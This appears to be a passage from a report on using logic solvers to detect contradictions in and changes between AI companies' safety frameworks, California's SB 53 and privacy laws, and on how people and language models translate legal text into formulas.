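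The first core may include formulas that aren't needed for the contradiction. A program can shrink the core by removing one formula at a time and rerunning the solver. If the remaining formulas still contradict one another, the program leaves that formula out; otherwise it puts it back. The final core is minimal, meaning that removing any one formula would make the rest satisfiable.

In scenario 5, the minimal core contains both rules of the toy policy, the facts that trigger them (D is false, while O and S are true), and the background fact that nobody can withhold and release the same model. The drafter can then ask whether each is right. The core does not identify which rule to change. A policy may also have several cores, so the drafter has to run the check again after each repair.

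### Publishing and redacting Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic promises to publish its Risk Reports, but says it may redact them for reasons of legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. If an encoder writes the promise as "publish the whole report", the solver will find a conflict whenever the report contains something the law forbids Anthropic to disclose.

Anthropic promises only to publish "a public version", and a redacted report satisfies that promise. The redaction clause is therefore an exception built into the duty. The exception is broad because the reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" the four listed. Anthropic could redact a report so heavily that no outsider can assess its conclusions and still keep the promise to publish. If the report covers no highly capable model, external review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit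 Trust requests it. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, but it only *aims* to keep redactions to a minimum.

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under its transparency section only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Anthropic's policy also allows redactions to meet contractual obligations to third parties. The two rules do not conflict, since Anthropic can redact less than its policy allows, but a contract could create a conflict. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. If Anthropic had promised an evaluator to keep the evaluator's involvement secret, and none of the statutory grounds for redaction applied, it could honour both duties only by not deploying the model. Once it had deployed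 the model, a court would have to decide which duty took priority, presumably the statutory one.

A less obvious problem concerns who may read the full report inside the company. Anthropic promises to share "final, unredacted" Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Suppose that one evaluation result involves classified information, and that the law allows only 50 of Anthropic's employees to see it. The following small encoding is an illustration, which Anthropic has not endorsed:

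- r: Anthropic issues a Risk Report.
- x: the report contains the restricted result.
- n: at least 200 employees see the restricted result.

| Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| r | Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| r → x | A report must document the evaluation results for each model it covers |
| (r ∧ x) → n | At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report |
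| ¬n | The law allows only 50 employees to see the result |

The first two formulas make x true, the third then makes n true, and the fourth makes n false. All four belong to the minimal core because dropping any one would let Anthropic satisfy the other three. Without the first, it could choose not to issue a report. Without the second, it could leave the result out. Without the third, it could restrict the readership, and without the fourth, it could share the result freely.

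This is a real conflict if such a result ever exists. Anthropic mentions national security restrictions as a reason to redact, and OpenAI has written that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It then set the figure of 200, explaining that some material might need tighter internal control.

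The passage listing Anthropic's grounds for redaction refers only to the public version of the report and the version for regular-clearance staff, though Anthropic could answer that the grounds apply to every version. The practical danger is small, because the policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer decide questions of interpretation, and the officer would surely not tell employees to break the law. Anthropic could remove the conflict by adding to this promise the legal exception it already makes for external reviewers.

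### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Two clauses in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seem to contradict each other. Under the first, a model at the High threshold "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. The second, a marginal-risk clause that one commentator called an escape hatch, lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in response to another developer's conduct.

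*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the document, says the clause applies if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework's wording is wider and covers a rival that might "develop or release" such a system, so an unreleased model could be enough to trigger the clause. The framework also requires OpenAI to share information to support its claim to be more protective than the rival, a condition the announcement omits.

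The two clauses do not conflict, because OpenAI wrote that it "could adjust" its safeguards, not that it must. It can satisfy both by leaving the safeguards alone. The difficulty is what happens when OpenAI uses the permission. Let S mean "the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and M "OpenAI has met every condition of the marginal-risk clause". There are two plausible encodings:

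release permitted ↔ S

release permitted ↔ (S ∨ M)

Under the first reading, the original duty always applies, although a rival's conduct may change what counts as sufficient. Under the second, the marginal-risk clause is an exception to the duty. The two readings give different results when M is true and S is false. The second fits the text better, because OpenAI writes of adjusting the safeguards "that we require", which suggests that the requirement itself changes. OpenAI also explains that a rival's conduct could limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce the risk.

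It is also unclear whether the marginal-risk clause takes priority over an earlier passage on how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other developers' safeguards. So it might judge weaker safeguards sufficient because a rival's model has already raised the baseline. Would OpenAI then have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival?

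If the marginal-risk clause governs every allowance for the baseline, the group can use the baseline to justify weaker safeguards only when the clause's conditions are met. If the group can consider the baseline independently of the clause, those conditions would lose much of their force. OpenAI does not state which passage prevails. Lawyers often let a specific rule override a general one, which favours the marginal-risk clause. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding that the clause's conditions apply whenever the group uses the baseline to justify weaker safeguards.

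Two companies could not both meet the condition of staying "more protective than the other AI developer" if each lowered its safeguards in response to the other. If p and q are their levels of protection, the first company must ensure that p > q and the second that q > p. These two formulas form an unsatisfiable core, although either company could resolve the conflict by restoring its safeguards. Anthropic's promise to "meet or exceed" certain competitors' risk reduction avoids this problem, because two companies with equal protection satisfy both p ≥ q and q ≥ p.

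### Five definitions of the worst risks

Conflicts between documents are harder to identify because the same word may have several meanings. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to "severe harm". The main term in OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is "systemic risk". OpenAI explains there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it also covers practices that go beyond the law.

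| Document | Size of the harm | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| RSP | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems | No number |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not limited to one incident |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | One incident, involving one of three kinds of model behaviour |
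| Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Also includes whatever SB 53 or the EU's AI Act covers |
| EU Code, which uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" | No number of deaths | Concerns the most capable general-purpose models |

SB 53's three kinds of behaviour are:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
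- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, and
- evading the control of the developer or user.

Suppose a large developer has a new model that could attack a region's hospitals and power companies without human oversight. The developer judges that one such attack could foreseeably kill 200 people and cause $5 billion in property damage. The risk is material, and training the model took enough computing power that both SB 53 and the EU rules cover it.

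| Document | Does the risk meet the definition? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Follow its published framework, summarize its risk assessment when it deploys the model, and send the state summaries of any assessments of internal use |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Withhold the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless further measures sufficiently minimize it |
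| EU Code | Yes, as a cyber risk | Assess the risk and document the results in a Model Report |
| Preparedness Framework | No, the harm is too small | Apply the High safeguards anyway if the model reaches that capability threshold |
| RSP | Probably not | Include the model in a Risk Report once it is public, but with no specific duty about this attack |

No company is subject to the obligations in every row. If OpenAI built the model, the first four rows would apply. If Anthropic built it, the RSP would apply, along with the law and Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

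The Preparedness Framework's definition requires "thousands" of victims, at least 40 times as many as SB 53's 50. That gap matters less for protection in this scenario than it might appear to, because OpenAI's safeguards depend on what the model can do, and this one would probably reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework's second tier for cyber risks repeats most of the wording of that threshold, and its third tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

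Small changes to the scenario give different results:

| Change | SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework's "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct every step of the attack | No | Yes | No |
| The attack kills 30 people, seriously injures 30 more and does little property damage | Yes | Yes, because it includes SB 53's risks | No |
| The model carries out 400 small attacks that kill ten people each | No | Unclear | Yes |

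In the first row, humans oversee the attack and it involves no weapon of the listed kinds, so SB 53's definition would not apply even if the attack killed thousands. The Frontier Governance Framework does apply, since its cyber category includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. In the second row, an encoder who copied only OpenAI's figure of "50 fatalities" would miss the 30 injured people, whom SB 53 counts. In the third, the total is 4,000 deaths, but no single incident reaches SB 53's threshold. OpenAI's older definition is therefore not simply a weaker version of the statutory one, and a company that wants to cover both has to check each separately.

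SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a competitor's chatbot does not count. This avoids the problem with Meta's old wording, under which a company might have justified its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

None of these differences creates a conflict, because the documents all require more assessment, protection or disclosure, and a developer can meet all these requirements. However, using one predicate for every definition of "catastrophic risk" will produce a false conflict, in which the same attack is both catastrophic and not catastrophic. Each definition needs its own predicate, and the encoder should link two predicates only where the texts support it.

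People can make the same mistake when they read a company's statements. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. If Anthropic wrote that the hospital-attacking model posed no catastrophic risk, the statement could be true under the RSP's definition but false under the statute's. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances, and Anthropic could point to the footnote explaining its usage. But the defence would be easier if Anthropic named the definition each time.

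### Apparent contradictions in privacy policies

Privacy researchers have more experience with conflicts in legal prose. Several groups have encoded parts of HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records. In 2006, May, Gunter and Lee encoded two versions of its rule on patients' consent and used a model checker to find properties that distinguished them. The same year, Barth and colleagues published a logic in which a disclosure must satisfy at least one rule that allows it and every rule that restricts it. This settles in advance what happens when both kinds of rule apply, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between duties to act, and much of a safety framework consists of such duties.

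DeYoung and colleagues went further in 2010 by encoding all the parts of HIPAA that concern the transmission of information, along with those of a financial privacy law. They showed that long, cross-referenced legal texts can be written in logic. They also found ambiguities in the laws, which someone had to resolve before a computer could check anything.

These teams translated the law by hand. PolicyLint, a tool that Andow and colleagues presented in 2019, automatically extracted statements from the privacy policies of 11,430 mobile apps and looked for policies that both claimed and denied collecting or sharing the same data. The two statements often use different words. For example, a company contradicts itself if it promises never to collect personal information but elsewhere admits to collecting email addresses. To catch this, the tool needs the fact that an email address is personal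 information.

Andow and colleagues reported that 14.2% of the policies, or about 1,600, contained contradictions that might mislead readers. They checked 510 contradictions by hand and found that some arose because American and European rules define terms differently. SB 53 and the companies' own policies similarly differ in how they define catastrophic risk.

In 2023 Cui and colleagues re-examined such contradictions with PoliGraph, a tool that connects statements across a whole policy instead of analyzing each sentence separately, and found that some of the earlier results were false alarms. A company may collect email addresses from adults but not from children, or use location data for maps but not for advertising. A tool that ignores whose data it is or how it is used will report such rules as contradictions. The 14.2% is therefore better read as the share of policies that deserve a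 closer look than as the share that contradict themselves.

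## Comparing successive versions of a policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. Each version replaces the last, so a duty in an old version cannot conflict with one in a new version. But anyone who relied on an old promise needs to know whether it is still in force. The change-impact analysis that Margrave performs on access rules can also compare duties between versions.

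### Searching for lost and gained duties

Let O₁ mean "the old version imposes the duty", O₂ "the new version imposes it", and K the background facts. The comparison takes two queries:

- Loss query: K ∧ O₁ ∧ ¬O₂
- Gain query: K ∧ ¬O₁ ∧ O₂

If only the loss query has a solution, the duty now applies in fewer situations. If only the gain query has one, it applies in more. If both do, the duty no longer applies in some situations but now applies in others. If neither does, the edit did not change when the duty applies.

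The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a simple case. In October 2024 Anthropic changed how often it had to test a model fully. Let c be the factor by which the model's effective compute has grown since the last full test (effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms). Let m be the number of months of later improvements, such as better prompting. Assuming that only the number of months changed, the two triggers are:

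Old: c ≥ 4 ∨ m ≥ 3

New: c ≥ 4 ∨ m ≥ 6

The loss query returns every case with c below 4 and m from 3 up to 6, such as a model with twice the effective compute after four months. The gain query has no solution, so the duty shrank. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than test more thoroughly and improve their methods. If the teams used the extra time that way, testing may have improved.

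Sometimes a new version keeps the trigger for a duty but changes what the duty requires. The encoder then searches for an action that violates one version and satisfies the other.

### Matching old terms with new ones

Both queries require the two versions to share a vocabulary. The encoder can reuse most predicates after a small edit, but if the policy has been rewritten, someone has to decide which new terms correspond to which old ones, and that decision can hide a change.

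Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The nearest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". An encoder who used one predicate for both thresholds would find no difference. Three smaller predicates reveal it:

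- B: the model gives such help with chemical or biological weapons.
- N: it gives such help with radiological or nuclear weapons.
- C: the chemical or biological weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The old trigger is B ∨ N and the new one is B ∧ C. The loss query returns a model that helps only with radiological or nuclear weapons, and one that helps only with less destructive chemical weapons. GovAI noticed the first change and found no explanation in the new text, but suggested that Anthropic may now think radiological and nuclear weapons are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could dispute the second result, because its private list of concerning weapons capabilities may already have left out the less destructive ones.

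### Three changes before the 2026 rewrite

In the first RSP, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. GovAI points out that Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. By version 2.2, the other developer's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world.

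The loss query returns a case in which an ordinary competitor is about to pass a threshold with weaker safeguards, but no catastrophe is imminent. The first version of the policy required Anthropic to keep its restrictions in that case, and the second allowed it to relax them. Anthropic's changelog describes the "most notable changes" of October 2024 at length but does not mention this one.

The next change concerned AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the numbered sets of safeguards that Anthropic matched to increasingly dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had promised to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The changelog for version 2.1, dated March 2025, records that Anthropic dropped this promise. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

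The old and new promises impose different duties, so the encoder has to compare them separately. A company breaks only the old promise if it reaches one level without having defined the next level's evaluations, and only the new one if it upgrades its safeguards without reconsidering its thresholds. Anthropic justified the change by saying, fairly, that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. But it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, less than two months after the change, so the old promise might soon have required it to have evaluations ready for ASL-4. Anthropic also added duties in version 2.1 by creating a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes and splitting its threshold for AI research in two.

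Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month in which Anthropic activated ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing model weights. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new one excludes all state-compromised insiders, as well as "sophisticated" ones, whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. Let A mean that an insider has or can request such access, S that a state has compromised the insider, and H that the insider is highly sophisticated:

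Old exclusion: S ∧ H

New exclusion: A ∨ S

| Insider | Old standard applies? | New standard applies? |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the weights, acting alone | yes | yes |
| Access to the weights, acting alone | yes | no |
| Compromised by a state, but not highly sophisticated | yes | no |
| Compromised by a state and highly sophisticated | no | no |

The gain query has no solution because anyone who satisfies S ∧ H also satisfies A ∨ S, so the duty only shrank. The main text of version 2.2 still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covers. The exclusion appears in a footnote, so someone who encoded only the main text would miss the change.

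Anthropic argued that the excluded insiders hardly affect the risks that ASL-3 addresses. The weapons risk comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights.

### Which duties to pause survived version 3.0

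In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The most disputed change concerned pausing. At the start of version 2.2, Anthropic had summed up the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

Before comparing the versions, the encoder has to decide whether that sentence was binding. It could be read strongly, as applying to every dangerous model, or weakly, as only an introduction to the detailed rules. On the weak reading, the explicit rules on pausing covered only models that needed ASL-3. GovAI reports that people disagree about this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the old promises "implied unilateral commitments", while others argue that they were stronger.

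The following encoding, again a demonstration, takes the strong reading and supposes that Anthropic has a highly capable model but cannot yet show that the model is safe.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2, strong reading | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | hold back | delay as needed |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, have strong safeguards | hold back | delay until able to match them |
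| Too little to tell | hold back | no duty to delay |
| At least one is about to have such a model, with dangerously weak safeguards | hold back, or lower the required safeguards under the exception | no duty to delay |

The clearest loss is in the third row, where Anthropic lacks information. According to GovAI, the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic must raise only if competitors raise theirs or it has a clear lead. When Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, the starting point determines which safeguards are required.

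The fourth row changed less than the headline suggests, because the old exception already let Anthropic go ahead. But its conditions for doing so changed:

- **Lobbying.** Under the exception, Anthropic had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 only requires it to describe, in a Risk Report, what it did to encourage regulation. It could satisfy that by reporting a small effort.
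- **Approval.** Under the old policy, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In version 3.0, the Trust must itself approve the Risk Report if comparisons with other developers play a major role in the decision to go ahead.

On the weak reading, Anthropic gave up less, but it still dropped contrary-to-duty obligations, which specify what to do after a failure. Under the earlier policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could put neither these nor equivalent interim measures in place, it had to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the problem was security, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. Version 3.0 includes a plan to maintain ASL-3 protections but has no comparable rule for what Anthropic must do if they fail. GovAI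 considers it unclear whether Anthropic would then pause.

Anthropic dropped other duties that attracted less attention. For example, version 2.2 required it to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than ASL-2, but version 3.0 has no such clause. Anthropic may have similar duties under its separate compliance framework, so the encoder must also decide which documents to include in the comparison.

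The gain query also has many solutions, because version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports, their external review, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards.

### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that its capability thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

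The second was that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

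GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the admission could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. If the admission no longer has that consequence, the company can be more candid about risk.

The same analysis sets out the main objections. Deploying a dangerous model in breach of a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action, whereas admitting high risk in a Risk Report and justifying deployment there will probably draw less. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was. Other developers might weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what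 to redact.

GovAI nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably after studying it. GovAI compares three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly and add new forms of disclosure. It prefers the third, partly because the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

How much was lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. GovAI already thought this unlikely, so it considers the loss small. Someone who thought a pause likely would consider it large, and comparing the texts cannot settle the disagreement. The texts do show that Anthropic's argument about careless competitors supports the change in the fourth row of the table better than the change in the third. GovAI also suggests firm promises that Anthropic could have made without much difficulty, such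 as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

### Smaller edits since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since the rewrite. Most of the text stayed the same, so the encoder can reuse most of the predicates.

Version 3.2, from April, requires Anthropic to get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers. Previously, Anthropic had to consult the Trust but could appoint a reviewer the Trust opposed. The Trust can now also demand an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The gain query returns a report on ordinary models for which the Trust requests a review, because only the new version requires a review in that case. The loss query has no solution for any of these three duties, so the new version only added to them.

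Anthropic also changed which internal models its Risk Reports must cover. In version 3.0, a report had to cover an internal model if Anthropic determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, in any of the policy's risk categories. Version 3.4 counts only risks from misalignment or automated research, and compares them with the risks of models in earlier reports. For models that Anthropic does not use for large-scale autonomous research, the two versions differ in at least three cases:

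| Internal model | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier than the public models only because it could help make chemical or biological weapons | must cover | need not cover |
| More prone to misalignment risk than the public models, but already in an earlier report | must cover | need not cover |
| Riskier in misalignment than any model in earlier reports, but no riskier than a public model released since | need not cover | must cover |

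The duty therefore moved. The first change is a loss, though perhaps a modest one, because outsiders cannot use an internal model unless they steal it or someone gives them access. The second avoids repetition, and the third covers models that the old rule missed. Anthropic's changelog lists the refined updates on individual models and the new coverage date for Risk Reports, but not the removal of weapons risks from this rule.

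Another easily overlooked edit changed the internal review requirement for Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to provide feedback on each report, while version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". If Anthropic asked for comments and received them only from the report's drafters, it would break the old rule but arguably satisfy the new one. Anthropic probably made this edit in version 3.1, whose changelog entry mentions internal feedback and describes the changes as mostly clarifications.

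### From OpenAI's beta to its current framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company limited a model's deployment or development based on its level of risk, which could be Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or lower.

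Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, keeps only the High and Critical levels and applies them to what a model can do before safeguards. It drops Low and Medium, neither of which had stopped a release. OpenAI now withholds a model rated High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If the person encoding the policy treats that phrase as equivalent to "Medium or lower after safeguards", the basic rule for release is the same in both versions.

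The rule for development may have become stricter. If safeguards reduced a model's risk from Critical to High, OpenAI could continue developing it under the beta, but version 2 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development too. The model passes version 2 only if High risk counts as sufficiently minimized. The two versions have no common scale, so the encoder has to decide whether it does.

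The removal of persuasion is a clearer loss. Persuasion was one of the beta's four risk categories, so OpenAI could not release a model whose persuasion risk remained High after safeguards. Version 2 no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies, such as its rules for users. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* did add Safeguards Reports, in which the company describes its protections and checks that they work. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports before recommending whether to deploy a model.

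Critics can prepare their queries before OpenAI publishes the next version of its framework. One query would search for a scenario in which the 2025 text requires a halt at Critical and the new text does not. Critics should also encode the monitoring rules that OpenAI announced outside the framework in August 2026. If OpenAI copies those rules into the new version, they will look like new duties to anyone who compares only the two frameworks.

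### What a redline shows and misses

Most people compare documents with a redline, which marks every word that someone added or deleted. A redline is easy to produce and needs no interpretation, but it does not show which edits matter. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), which compares web pages automatically, reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the only change it described was a different featured article on the page. It rated the change low in severity, but a person still had to read the entry to learn that no duty had changed. After a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would mark almost everything.

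A redline can also miss a change in a clause's effect when the clause's wording stays the same. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is worded identically in versions 3.0 and 3.4, but it depends on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic has redefined. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. If the recent pace is faster than the 2018–2024 pace, a model that only matched it might meet that test and fail the current one. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost now qualifies even if progress has not sped up. A solver would find both cases because it applies the definition wherever the term appears.

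The solver can check only what the encoder has put into the formulas. If a single predicate stands for "Anthropic obtains internal feedback", the solver will not detect that the reviewers no longer have to be separate, whereas a redline will mark the deleted word. It makes sense to start with a redline, encode the changed clauses and any that depend on them, and then run the queries.

Neither method can show whether a change was wise. For version 2.2, the loss query returns a scenario in which an engineer with access to the weights decides to steal them. Anthropic accepts that case because it thinks few employees could carry out such a theft and the added risk is small. Someone who believes one stolen copy could cause a disaster would see the same scenario as a reason to reject the change.

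## Whether people and language models encode a text the same way

A solver analyzes the encoding and not the policy itself, so a translation error can create a false gap or hide a real one. A valid proof can also fall short of its purpose, as Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) showed in *MAGS*. They had language-model agents write formal safety rules for short command-line programs, then translate and repair 100 such programs until a verifier could prove that each obeyed the rules. All 100 passed, but only 82 passed independent security tests. The 18 failures mostly involved issues such as privileged access, which the formal rules did not fully represent.

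One safeguard is to have several people or language models encode the same text separately and compare the results.

### Experiments with people

*ICAIL 2021*, an account of that year's conference on AI and law, describes an experiment of this kind that Alice Witt presented there. Over two weeks, Witt's team had three people with legal training encode the same short sections of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, each worked alone on the sections that permit fair dealing, the use of a work for purposes such as study, criticism or news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on predicates, then separately encoded sections on the nature and infringement of copyright.

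For each pair of participants, Witt's team divided the number of predicates and rules the two had in common by the average number they had written. The team then standardised names and tenses, fixed rules that would not run, and repeated the calculation.

| | Predicates in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no agreed vocabulary | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after clean-up | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, agreed vocabulary | 58% | 1% |
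| Week 2, after clean-up | 85% | 39% |

These figures understate the agreement, because the team's program compared the rules' text rather than their meaning. One person may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two. The program finds no match, although a solver would show they are equivalent. The two weeks also covered different sections, so the agreed vocabulary may not explain all of the improvement.

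Some of the differences did affect the meaning. One participant used a single predicate for "research or study", while another used several. An Australian court has considered the two words separately. The Act lists matters to which regard "shall" be had, and one of the three participants encoded them as plain statements instead of obligations.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams the harder task of turning part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that tells people whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt covers three kinds of debt that generally survive bankruptcy: debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support, and student loans. A tool has to consider each kind separately, since one person may have all three. Only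 two tools did this correctly, one from each type of team.

Several computer scientists concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. The law students usually understood the statute, but the outlines they wrote for their partners sometimes left out how to treat a person with several debts. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the program worked and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code.

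The teams also had to deal with an ambiguous phrase. Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would impose "undue hardship", which American courts assess in two main ways. None of the nine computer-science teams recognised the ambiguity. Six left the phrase for the user to interpret, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one ignored it. All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity, but five resolved it by making the courts' tests stricter and easier to program. For example, many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line. Similarly, if an encoder turned Anthropic's "promptly" into "within seven days", the solver would analyse a more precise rule than the company wrote.

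The participants were students and recent graduates who had at most five hours, and they had to write working software as well as interpret the law. A careful team encoding a safety framework should do better than two in 15. But the participants did not notice their errors, so an encoder's confidence is poor evidence that an encoding is right.

### How language models translate rules

Researchers now use language models for much of this work. Their systems combine some or all of these steps:

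1. **Draft a vocabulary.** A model lists the predicates and other variables it needs and describes each in ordinary words.
2. **Translate more than once.** Several models, or several runs of one model, encode the text without access to one another's output.
3. **Check equivalence.** A solver applies the earlier test for ambiguous triggers to two encodings, which are equivalent if no scenario separates them.
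4. **Translate back.** A model turns the formula into prose, a fresh run encodes that prose, and a solver compares the two formulas.
5. **Test on cases.** The researchers run the encoding on situations for which they already know the right answer.

Amazon sells a service that uses most of these steps to check a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and the results below come from the paper's conference version, by An, Bayless and colleagues. A language model splits the policy into passages, drafts variables and rules for each, and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. Three models then translate each chatbot answer into a logical claim. A solver compares the three translations and checks whether the claim follows from the policy.

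An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each. It should have approved the answer in 1,131 of the 1,689 tests and rejected it in the other 558.

| Setting | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 (28%) | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 (17%) | 14 | 99.2% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 (15%) | 10 | 99.4% |

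Soundness here means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, so the figure means little without the second column. In the strictest setting, the service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrong (about 6%), and withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. Amazon accepts this trade-off because a wrong approval can harm a customer, whereas someone can revise or review an unapproved answer.

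The table also shows how often translators share mistakes. With one translation, the service wrongly approved 27 of 558 answers, or 4.8%. If three translators each erred at that rate independently, all three would err on the same answer about once in 9,000 answers, so 558 answers should produce no wrong approvals, but Amazon found ten. One likely reason is that all three translations rely on the same encoding of the policy, which nobody had corrected by hand for this test.

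None of these figures measures how much of the policy the model encoded correctly. To assess that, Amazon uses automatic consistency checks, test cases and human inspection. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, after people spent several hours correcting the encoding, the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45%, and the number of wrong answers it approved fell from two to zero. The study used only 62 answers, and the people correcting the encoding had already seen some of them.

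### What back-translation can miss

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested the fourth step on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the first formula matched the one made from the back-translation for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. After up to three rounds of repair, the match rate was 79% to 86%. It rose to 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law when Claude diagnosed the faults in GPT's work.

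These percentages count the rules for which two formulas agree, not the rules the model translated correctly. Repair can also produce a match by changing only the back-translation or the second formula, leaving the original encoding unchanged. The rise from 45% to 85% in one test therefore probably overstates how much the encodings improved.

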